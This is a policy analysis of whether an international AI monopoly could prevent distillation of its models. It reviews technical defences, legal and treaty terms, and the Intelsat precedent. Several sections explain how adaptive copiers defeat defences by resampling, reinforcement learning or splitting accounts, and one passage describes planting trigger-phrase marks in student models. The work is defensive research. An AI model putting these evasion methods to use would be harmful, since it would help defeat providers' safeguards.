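The guess depends on followers still learning from the leaders' published methods. A single international body would probably keep its best methods secret, so outsiders would lose one of the cheaper ways to catch up and depend more on the answers they bought. If the body also sold access only to a six-month-old model, a rival six months behind that model would be a year behind the body's latest work.

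A follower's lag on a general index is also a poor guide to its lag in the abilities a monopoly would most want to keep exclusive. K3 came close to Fable 5 on the ECI but was far behind the American models in the browser attacks. An international body would need to test its rivals' models directly for those abilities and compare the results with how its own model performs when the filters are off.

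## Tests of technical defences against distillation

An international body that sold access to its models could try to lengthen outsiders' lag by sending less text, sending text that teaches a student model less, planting marks in the text that would show up in a model trained on it, or cutting off customers who seem to be copying. Commercial providers already use some of these measures, and researchers have tested others on small models. The service must still be useful, because the body offers countries access to capable AI in return for not building their own.

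### Hiding the reasoning

Many providers summarise reasoning traces and no longer reveal the probabilities of individual tokens. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped letting customers write the first words of the model's answer. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic summarised the reasoning Claude did between tool uses. The code also showed that Anthropic's API added descriptions of invented tools to the instructions in some sessions, presumably to spoil the records as training data.

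Summaries make it harder for honest users to check the model's work, but apart from any effect on distillation, they reportedly stop the model from leaking passwords and other secrets it memorised in training.

Earlier tests found that summaries teach a student less than full traces do. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Oxford and Tübingen tested whether this difference lasts when the copier keeps training. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, obtained through a flaw that they reported to the companies. They trained another copy on rough traces that a weak model had reconstructed from the summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, the two students did about equally well. In a similar test with an open-weight teacher, the reconstructed traces taught less at first, but reinforcement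 learning removed nearly all of the difference on the harder problems.

This result is probably explained by the different ways in which distillation and reinforcement learning improve a student. Training on a teacher's solutions increases the number of problems the student can solve at least once in many attempts, even if it still usually fails. Reinforcement learning then makes the occasional successes common. A rough account of the teacher's reasoning is enough for the distillation step.

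The test covered only mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Summaries may give more protection in work that is harder to check, such as legal argument, because reinforcement learning is harder there.

A provider can also refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Anthropic's filters on cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped a rival from using Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills, but they also block answers for the engineers who defend hospitals and banks.

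### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a way to send full traces that make poor training material. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and often several tokens would do nearly as well. The method steers the model towards the ones that would help a student least. Since the provider can't see the copier's model, it estimates the effect on a small stand-in model of its own. In simplified form, the new probability p′ of a token is

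p′ ∝ p × exp(−λv)

where p is the teacher's usual probability, v is the estimated benefit to a student of training on that token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two words fit a sentence, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and v is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. At λ = 0.5, the first word's probability falls to 36% and the second's rises to 64%. A higher λ teaches the student less, but it also pushes the teacher towards words that it would normally avoid.

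Some defences visibly damage the teacher's writing. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, the defended teacher answered a question about airplane seats by writing "raid" over and over and restating the question. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows a trace that reads normally for a few sentences and then repeats one character. Someone who only wants the final number may not mind, but nobody could check the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests of such defences should measure fluency and usability as well as the teacher's accuracy.

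The method is also slow and hard to tune. It nearly tripled the time the teacher took to answer the primary-school problems in GSM8K and nearly quadrupled it for the competition problems in MATH. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the stand-in with a smaller model and kept the same strength, the teacher's own GSM8K score fell to 21%. They had to halve the strength to bring it back to 82%.

### Copiers who adapt

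Researchers first tested these defences against a passive copier, which asks each question once and trains equally on every answer. A real copier can study the answers and change its approach. In other areas of AI security, such as blocking prompts that trick chatbots into breaking their rules, many defences passed tests against a fixed attacker but failed against one that adapted.

Allouah and colleagues therefore treat distillation as a game with two moves. The provider first alters its answers, within a limit on how far they may drift from the originals. The copier then sees the altered answers and chooses which to learn from most. A provider should judge a defence by how much the student learns after the copier's best reply. In their experiments the copier could only give extra weight to the most useful answers it already had, so these results too are a lower bound on how much a student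 could learn.

They also designed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model:

p′ ∝ p^(1−γ) × s^γ

Here s is the small model's probability for the token, and γ is the small model's share of influence. If the teacher gives a token a high probability and the small model doesn't, the teacher has probably learned something that the small model hasn't, and the blend makes that token less likely. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student.

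| Test | Defence | Teacher's score | Student, passive copier | Student, adaptive copier | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

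Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's GSM8K score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5 when the copier was passive. Neither antidistillation sampling nor PoE held up well against the adaptive copier. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score by only 5 points, about as much as the teacher's. PoE did slightly better, lowering the student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by about 6. An AI judge also found PoE's reasoning easier to check, and the judge's ratings mostly agreed with a person's on a sample of 30 traces.

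In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, researchers at ETH Zurich varied the number of requests the copier could make. Antidistillation sampling originally reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. When the copier could ask the same questions several times and clean up the answers, the student's loss of accuracy shrank to a few percent at the weaker settings. At the stronger settings, the copier also recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, with no more requests than an honest user would need. Honest users ask again when they get a wrong answer, so the more a defence damages the answers, the more retries the provider must allow everyone.

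Reinforcement learning also undid the defence at all but its strongest setting. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the first two teachers did almost as well as a student trained on clean answers. The strongest setting had a lasting effect only because it made the teacher very inaccurate.

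The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably stop a company from using the defence, because customers would switch to a competitor. A monopoly might accept the loss because its customers couldn't switch. But countries would then get a worse model than they had been promised, which would give them a reason to build their own.

### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite each trace before the customer received it. To find the best rewriting instructions, they had a model propose some, trained small student models on the rewritten traces, and used the instructions that most lowered the students' performance to guide the next proposals.

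The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the main students had between 1 and 3 billion. Rewriting pushed student accuracy below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a reduction of up to 61%. The teacher's score rose from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K, and by about 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. Ma and colleagues also tested two adaptive copiers, one that paraphrased the traces before training and one that gave more weight to the informative steps. Both produced worse students than a passive copier.

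These would be the best results of any defence here, but the rewriting had removed most of the text of the traces. Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had published and found that rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to 2. In 72% of cases, no more than five words remained. On this evidence, the defence works mainly by withholding the reasoning, which also explains why paraphrasing didn't help the copier. A user would get a correct answer with almost no explanation.

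The rise in the teacher's accuracy probably wouldn't carry over to a monopoly. The rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the teacher and could correct its mistakes. An international body would have no stronger model to correct its best one, and a weaker rewriter might add mistakes. Ma and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a copier follows distillation with reinforcement learning.

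*Answer-then-Edit*, a 2026 proposal for editing traces, would spare authorised users this loss by sending them the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version. The paper suggests that defences may have to rely more on access control and monitoring. But in an international arrangement, the authorised users would presumably be countries in good standing, and they are the most likely to copy the model.

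### Linking answers across accounts

Defences that change a model's text risk making it less natural, as *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) notes. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing only the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. The provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has asked in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers.

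If a copier controls fifty accounts and each asks about the leaking tank in slightly different words, the copier would normally collect fifty independent solutions. Under this method, all fifty answers use the same random numbers and come out much alike, because each account is asking its first question of that kind. An honest user with one account notices nothing, because every further question gets fresh random numbers.

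In the simplest case, the model produces samples without taking a question. If K accounts collect T samples each, the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). When the provider links the accounts, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so a copier with 50 accounts learns as if it had one, and its gap is about seven times as large as it would be without the link. With real questions, the number of question groups the copier covers takes the place of K, so the protection is weaker for a copier who asks about many subjects.

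Diao and colleagues used a teacher model with 397 billion parameters and student models with 7 or 8 billion. HumanEval tests how well models write short programs.

| Student | Test | Before training | Ordinary answers | Linked answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
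| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The losses claimed in the written discussion of the GSM8K results are larger than these and don't match the scores in the table. By those scores, the students kept more than half of what they would have gained from ordinary answers. The setup also favoured the defence, because the copier asked ten versions of every question, and linked answers to near-identical questions are especially repetitive. Diao and colleagues concede that a copier who worked out how the provider groups questions might get around the method, but they did not test this.

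The method does little harm to honest users. Organisations that legitimately ask similar questions from many accounts would get less varied answers, but Diao and colleagues suggest giving them a separate, unlinked service. The method does nothing against a copier who needs only one account. A country in good standing could buy all its answers openly under one contract, unless the body limited how much each account could buy.

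### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider puts in its outputs so that it can recognise them later. Some watermarks also leave a trace in any model trained on the marked text. Diao and colleagues report that Sander and others (2024) called such marks "radioactive" and could detect them even when only a small fraction of the training data carried them. However, *RAPID* (2026), a study of defences for image generators, warns that ordinary watermarks may not reliably survive further training.

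Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to plant a different kind of mark, a secret association between a trigger phrase and a target phrase, in 10% of the traces. Student models trained on the traces learned the association, so an investigator could put the trigger in questions to a suspect model and look for the target in its answers.

With five questions, this check identified students built on Llama-3.1-8B every time, Qwen2.5-1.5B 98% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 55% of the time. With twenty, it identified all three at least 99% of the time. Its false alarm rate on unmarked models was zero with five questions and at most 2% with twenty. An older method based on swapping synonyms wrongly flagged unmarked models in more than three-quarters of its trials. Filtering or rephrasing the text failed to remove the new mark and made the students worse at mathematics. Marking the traces did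 not reduce the teacher's accuracy.

A body that accused a state of copying would need stronger evidence than this. Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting, and even zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The trials also reused the same few models, so they give little indication of how often the check would flag an unrelated model. A model could also pick up the mark from AI-written text that customers had published on the web, even if its developer never bought an answer. Still, a mark that the body had chosen in secret would be better evidence than K3's tendency to call itself Claude.

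Watermarks don't prevent copying. An investigator also needs to query the suspect model, and a government that kept its copy inside its own ministries might never allow this. But if the body gave each country a different watermark, it could find out whose answers a third country had trained on, which it couldn't learn from its sales records.

### Detecting copiers by their behaviour

Providers also look for signs of distillation in the requests they receive. Anthropic says it has built classifiers, which separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems, which recognise patterns typical of distillation. Some of these tools look for attempts to draw out the model's reasoning, and others look for groups of accounts working together. The accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Moonshot's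 accounts were harder to link because they used several kinds of access.

Anthropic has also tightened identity checks in programmes for universities, security researchers and start-ups, which copiers most often used to open fraudulent accounts. Honest applicants therefore face more checks too. Anthropic also shares technical signs of copying with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities.

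Anthropic has reported how many accounts and exchanges it caught, but not what share of all copying they represent or how many honest customers it wrongly flagged. Because copiers are rare, even a low rate of false flags can affect more honest customers than copiers. If a provider had 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that caught 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would flag about 21,600 copiers and 100,000 honest customers.

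A milder response would do less harm to people the detector flagged by mistake. *RAPID* cites a report by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 passes requests flagged as possible distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A wrongly flagged customer still gets an answer, and a copier trains on a weaker model's outputs. *RAPID* also notes that copiers who know about a detector can change their behaviour to avoid it.

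*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* concludes from public reports that this kind of detection probably works only after the fact. The MiniMax and Gemini cases are partial exceptions because Anthropic and Google say they noticed them in progress, but MiniMax still sent millions of requests.

### How much protection a monopoly could expect

Refusing to answer is the only one of these measures that prevents copying outright, and it works only for subjects a provider is willing to withhold from everyone. Most of the others make copying slower or more expensive, and watermarks only help identify the copier afterwards.

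| Measure | Effect on copying | Largest student in the tests | Main weakness against a state with open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a subject | Prevents it for that subject | None; one reported real case | Honest users lose the subject too |
| Summarised reasoning | Delays it | 3 billion parameters | The state can pay for reinforcement learning |
| Antidistillation sampling and PoE | Delay it slightly | 3 billion | The state can ask again and choose the best answers |
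| Trace rewriting | Delays it | 3 billion in the main tests | Removes most of the explanation customers pay for |
| Linked answers | Delay it for copiers with many accounts | 8 billion | One account is enough |
| Watermarks | Only attribute it | 8 billion | The state can keep its model private |
| Account-level detection | Delays and attributes it | Real commercial campaigns | The state is a legitimate customer |

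Nobody has published a test of any of these defences against a well-funded state. In many of the tests on GSM8K, the copier got about 5,200 problems, roughly 1/3,000 of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. The tests also measure lost accuracy, but a plan like Forethought's depends on how many months a defence would add to a rival's lag.

Some measures might work better together. Linked answers give a copier a reason to concentrate its questions in a few accounts, where an unusual volume is easier to detect. This could be a real obstacle for a company using false names. A country in good standing needs no false names, so the body would have to set limits in the terms on which it sold access.

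## Contracts, laws and access terms that could limit distillation

Commercial providers already forbid distillation in their terms of access, and if their accusations are right, several developers have broken those terms on a large scale. An international body could start from the same contracts, but its customers would be governments, and it could write these terms into a treaty.

### What providers' terms forbid

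*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compared the terms of eight AI developers as they stood in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI forbade customers to use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's ban on competing products extended to training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Microsoft forbade customers to use its Copilot assistant to "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service".

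These differences would matter to a monopoly. OpenAI's clause applies only to competing models, and a ministry that trained a model for its own staff would arguably compete with nobody, though it could still end the monopoly's exclusivity. Microsoft's clause would probably cover the ministry's model, as well as less direct uses such as having the shared model mark a student model's answers. Meta loosened its terms with Llama 3.1 in 2024, replacing its ban on using outputs to improve other models with a requirement that the names of derived models begin with "Llama".

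OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged that the campaigns they reported in February 2026 broke their terms, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

### Whether a court would enforce them

Under American law, a provider probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers. If it did, it could sue anyone who copied them, including people who had never agreed to its terms. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that it would not register material that a machine produces without creative control by a person. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user says what to make but the machine determines how it is made. Providers have mostly given up any claim anyway. OpenAI's terms,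 for example, assign its rights in an answer, "if any", to the user.

American courts usually hold people to terms they clicked to accept, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A developer who trains on conversations that customers posted online, as Vicuna's developers did, does not agree to the model provider's terms by doing so.

A contract claim may fail even against a direct customer. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract is mostly state law, so a court may reject a contract claim that would recreate a right Congress left out of copyright. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree about when it applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeal court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, because a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright.

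In 2022 another appeal court reached the opposite conclusion. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim because it was equivalent to a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley think an AI company that sued a distiller would be in almost exactly this position.

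Competition law is a further obstacle to enforcing bans on building competing models. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it offers access on condition that the customer doesn't compete. One appeal court found a copyright licence unlawful because it barred the customer from competing for 99 years. Henderson and Lemley also think the bans are unfair, because AI companies train on other people's text, claim that the law permits it, and then forbid others to train on their models' outputs. They conclude that these bans are the terms most likely to fail in court.

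A provider would still have a reasonable chance of enforcing its terms in some courts. According to a 2017 count, five federal appeal circuits followed the *ProCD* approach, though Henderson and Lemley think one of them may be moving away from it. Their predictions were also untested, because when they wrote in late 2024 no developer had sued to enforce such terms, and providers had done little more than suspend accounts.

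Trade-secret law might limit distillation in narrower cases. Toner says that if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, it could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. But trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, and a provider would struggle to claim that an answer is secret after selling it. The law probably protects hidden reasoning traces better, since the provider keeps them from customers.

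Providers have a stronger legal case when the distiller lied to get access. CNAS thinks using false credentials may be wire fraud and may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. Henderson and Lemley expect that act to help providers little, but they focus mainly on customers who misuse what they obtained, so both views could be right. Fraud law would not help against a country that bought model outputs openly.

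Most of this is American law, and a court elsewhere might enforce a clause that an American court would not. A provider that won its case would still have to enforce the judgment abroad. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS warns that such services can close and reopen under a new company name. A government would be even harder to sue, because states can often claim immunity in other countries' courts, though less often over commercial dealings.

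A supply agreement between an international body and a government would be much easier to defend than terms a company imposes on millions of users. In a 2024 case about scraping posts from the social network X, a federal judge in California ruled that X's terms would create a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress enacted. But he said he was not dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, which a supply agreement would be.

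### The American response in 2026

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office set out its accusations in a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to CNAS, the memorandum also committed the government to sharing information with American AI companies and previewed steps to hold the foreign groups accountable.

A day earlier, Toner told senators in testimony that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that it was unclear how important it was or how feasible it was to defend against. She asked them to avoid measures aimed only at distillation, because these could make American products harder to use or divert effort from worse threats, such as the theft of model weights. She also wanted the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation campaigns and whether the Chinese government helps them.

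AI companies already share some information about distillation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they warn each other about cyber threats. Toner said that company lawyers recommend limiting this sharing, and she asked the Justice Department for clearer guidance. CNAS says the lawyers are cautious because distillers abuse an ordinary commercial service, while such warnings usually concern malware and break-ins. The Stored Communications Act also restricts what providers may disclose about their customers.

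CNAS proposes that companies share signals that don't include the content of prompts, such as account details, network addresses and hashes (short codes computed from prompts). If two providers recorded matching hashes, they would know that one campaign was using both services, and neither would have to reveal its customers' prompts.

CNAS also wants foreign resellers put on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. This might not cut them off, because in June 2026 the department did not treat answering API requests as supplying a controlled item. To address this, CNAS proposes an emergency presidential order that would first bar American providers from serving named Chinese developers, then block the developers' assets if they continued. H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed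 unanimously in April, would authorise such sanctions and have the State Department publish a list of offenders.

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks would be much stronger evidence than traffic logs if outsiders could check them. Fedasiuk supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. He thinks a ban on the technique would be unenforceable, since any customer can use the answers it receives as training data.

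MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill introduced in Congress on 22 October that would require NIST, the US standards agency, to define distillation attacks with help from industry, and to publish voluntary advice on preventing them.

Some evidence that enforcement slows developers emerged late in the year. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI had missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards had apparently delayed it by weeks. The same person expected new American limits on computing to cause a longer delay, into the first quarter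 of 2027 or later.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A source told Reuters that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

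Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA that measures against distillation have an effect sooner than limits on computing, because they target the later training behind intermediate releases. Limits on computing affect the very large first training runs behind flagship models. A monopoly that wanted a long lead would probably need both kinds of restriction, since a strong base model and a large supply of another model's answers can partly substitute for each other.

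### Terms that a treaty body could set

An international body could require much more of its customers than a company can. The table gives seven possible terms.

| Term | What it stops | How a breach would show | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training with outputs | Open distillation by companies and ministries | Watermarks, informers, audits of training data | Small local models trained on the shared model's answers |
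| Named users and logging | Resale, and copying through false accounts | Requests that no registered user can explain | Privacy, and slower sign-up |
| Volume cap | Bulk collection, if the cap is low | The body's own meter | Rationing |
| No raw reasoning traces | Direct copying of the reasoning | Prompts written to draw it out | Answers are harder to check |
| Tuning only on the body's machines | Most legitimate reasons to train on outputs elsewhere | Training on the answers found elsewhere | The country must hand over its own data |
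| Inspection of recipients' computing | Large secret training runs | Undeclared chips, or training data nobody can account for | Exposure of commercial and military secrets |
| Loss of good standing | Further collection | Depends on evidence from the other terms | A whole population may lose the service |

A ban on training with outputs would give the body clear grounds for complaint, which Forethought's draft treaty lacks. The ban would be as hard to enforce as Fedasiuk says, and it would need careful drafting. CNAS describes developers collecting a stronger model's answers and reasoning, but also using the model to remove errors from their own training data and to grade their student's work. The cleaned data may not contain a single sentence the teacher wrote, so the ban would need wording like Microsoft's "directly or indirectly" to cover this. It would also need to excuse a developer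 that accidentally picked up some of the shared model's text from the public web.

With named users and logs, the body could use companies' existing detection methods more effectively than the companies can. A distillation campaign today can split its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each sees only some of them. Amazon also promises customers that it won't show their prompts to the companies whose models it hosts. A body that sold access only through its own service would see every request.

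Many governments would want to run their own national portal and pass citizens' questions on to the international body. The portal would mix requests made for distillation with ordinary ones, as resellers do now. The body could ask for a code for each person behind a request, but a government that issues the codes can also issue them for people who don't exist. Stricter checks would require governments to tell a foreign organisation what each citizen asks, which many would refuse to do.

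If the body agreed to tune its model for users, it would remove most of their honest reasons for training other models on its answers. A ministry that wanted a version that writes better in a minority language or knows the national tax code could send the body its examples and use the adapted model over the API. OpenAI already sells business customers a service of this kind. The body would have to test every adapted model, because researchers cited by Henderson and Lemley removed ChatGPT's safeguards with less than a dollar's worth of tuning. The service would not help a hospital that needed to run a model without an internet connection.

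Because distillation needs few chips, inspectors could not find every run by looking for hardware. They would do better to examine the training data at declared sites and query finished models. A right to query models would also make watermarks useful. States would probably insist on exempting military sites, and a government could hide a distilled model in one.

Loss of good standing is a severe penalty, and members might hesitate to impose it based on a statistical test. A milder approach, based on CNAS's proposal to escalate sanctions in steps, could first move a suspected country to an older model, then limit its volume, and cut it off only if the copying continued. The country would still keep every answer it had already collected.

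### Working out a volume cap

A cap on tokens is the simplest term to check, because the body can count the tokens it sends. A country allowed 1 billion tokens a day could collect 80 billion in 80 days, which is the total assumed for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

The assumption of 80 billion tokens may be low. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the same exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would take five to thirteen months to collect under this cap. Anthropic's latest figure is much larger. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to several Chinese developers together. At 5,000 tokens each, these would contain about 1 trillion tokens.

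Distillers can also manage with far fewer tokens. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens, about a week's allowance.

The next table shows how long a country would take to collect each of these amounts if it used its whole allowance for copying. The last column shows how many people the same allowance would serve if each person asked five questions a day and each question with its answer took 1,000 tokens.

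| Daily cap | 6.4 billion tokens (R1's fine-tuning set) | 80 billion (the example run) | 1 trillion (Anthropic's September figure) | People served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 320 days | 11 years | 137 years | 4,000 |
| 200 million | 32 days | 13 months | 14 years | 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 6 days | 80 days | 2.7 years | 200,000 |
| 25 billion | 6 hours | 3 days | 40 days | 5 million |

A cap of 200 million tokens would delay the example run by about a year, which would help a plan that aims at a short-term monopoly, but it would serve only 40,000 people. Serving one person in ten in a country of 50 million would require a cap of about 25 billion tokens, and the government could then match the example run in 32 days by diverting a tenth of the allowance. A cap low enough to prevent copying would therefore also prevent wide use. The conflict is probably worse than the table shows,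 because agents that write software read and produce far more text than people asking questions.

Countries could also pool their allowances. Ten countries, each capped at 1 billion tokens a day, could collect 80 billion tokens in eight days, and any one of them could then train on the whole collection. A cap that counted only the tokens the model writes would spare honest users who need it to read long documents. But it would hardly restrict a developer that wanted the model to grade its student model's work, because a grade can be a single number.

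A more promising design would cap use of only the best model and let countries use an older one freely. Most translation, teaching and office work doesn't need the best model. Countries could copy the older model as much as they liked, but if it were a year behind, the monopoly would lose little. The body would have to persuade countries that limited access to the frontier was still a fair exchange for not building their own models.

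### What a treaty adds to a contract

Under general international law, a state is responsible for what its own ministries do, but not automatically for what private companies do on its territory. A treaty could require each government to ban unauthorised distillation in its own law and to investigate suspected cases. A government that only knew about a campaign, as the American agencies think Beijing probably did, would then breach the treaty if it did nothing.

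National laws would also bind people a contract can't, such as a company that trains on answers it bought from one of the monopoly's customers. Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private terms for restricting harmful uses of AI. But they also think bans on competition are bad policy, and a monopoly treaty would involve parliaments passing one. The body running the monopoly would have to show that the ban prevented a danger and didn't just protect its income.

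An agreement between states could also add inspection and a larger penalty. A state can agree to let inspectors into data centres, whereas a company can't demand to see a customer's. If a company closes an account, the customer can still use a competitor. Forethought's plan would also take away a country's share of the profits and its trade in AI-related goods. Nuclear suppliers attach similar conditions to reactors and fuel.

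A treaty would not make copying easier to prove. The treaty body would still depend on logs, watermarks and inspectors, and a powerful member could dispute the evidence and delay a vote for months. The treaty would also not bind states that stayed out, and those states could buy collections of model outputs from members or their companies.

A member state could also collect the shared model's answers for two years in good standing, give notice, and train on them after inspections end. The treaty could extend the ban beyond membership, but the body would then have no benefits left to withdraw from a state that broke it.

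## Whether generous sharing and a lasting monopoly conflict

Treaty terms can slow a country that wants to copy the monopoly's model, but a patient government could get past most of them. It is therefore doubtful that a monopoly which shares generously can last. The argument that it can't has four steps:

1. States agree not to develop advanced AI themselves because they receive access to the monopoly's models.
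2. Access that is useful to a whole country gives that country the model's outputs in bulk.
3. A country with those outputs can train a model that comes close to the shared one.
4. Once a country has such a model, the monopoly has lost its exclusivity.

If every step holds, a more generous bargain brings a shorter monopoly.

### How well the steps hold

Other countries' agreement does seem to depend partly on access. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be shutting them out. But the access he proposes in return is help with adapting open-weight models, shared regional computing centres, and public money for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. A government could accept all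 of this without querying the newest frontier model.

How much a state can demand depends on what it could do alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments considered threatening to build a rival system when the United States set up the satellite organisation Intelsat. They realised their technology wasn't good enough and negotiated the best deal they could get. Many countries today are in a similar position with frontier AI and might settle for modest benefits. Countries that could credibly build their own AI would hold out for the best access, and they also have the base models, chips and engineers to copy what they receive.

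Sharing a model through an API widely enough to be useful means releasing enough outputs for others to copy it, because a volume cap low enough to prevent copying would also prevent wide use. An agreement to share only revenue and scientific results would mostly avoid this problem.

The experiments and the record of Chinese developers give only mixed support to the claim that a country can approach the shared model's abilities by training on its outputs. A country could probably get close in the skills it asked about if it started with a strong base model, but probably not with a weak one.

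Even a perfect copy of a shared model would end the body's exclusivity only if the model had reached the level of capability that the members reserve for the body. If that level is the ability to do AI research without human help, and the body sells a model that can write letters and routine software, copying that model would leave its monopoly intact. The four-step argument is therefore strong against a body that shares its best model, but much weaker against one that shares only models it would be content for everyone to have. The members would have to agree on the level, though, and recipients would want access to the models above it.

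### Why Intelsat lost its monopoly

Intelsat shared a great deal with its members and later lost its monopoly. Under the interim agreements of 1964, members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to all inventions and technical data, according to Forethought. The permanent rules that replaced these agreements in 1973 were narrower. Intelsat's Operating Agreement let members use inventions without payment only in connection with Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, a member had to agree on "fair and reasonable terms" with the invention's owner. An AI body that let countries use its models' answers but not train on them would impose a similar limit.

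Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. Its members then set up regional rivals, beginning with Western Europe's Eutelsat, which won Intelsat's approval in 1979. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) explains that Intelsat could object to a separate system that would cause it "significant economic harm", but probably couldn't enforce an objection against a determined member.

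In November 1984 the United States, the largest member, gave up on exclusivity when President Reagan (1984) declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". All 108 other members supported a resolution urging governments not to help create rival systems between the United States and Europe, but the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), soon authorised one.

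The United States did protect Intelsat's main business at first by banning the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network, according to an FCC text reproduced on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency. When it eased these limits in 1991, the chairman of one rival operator told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the monopoly would be over in five years.

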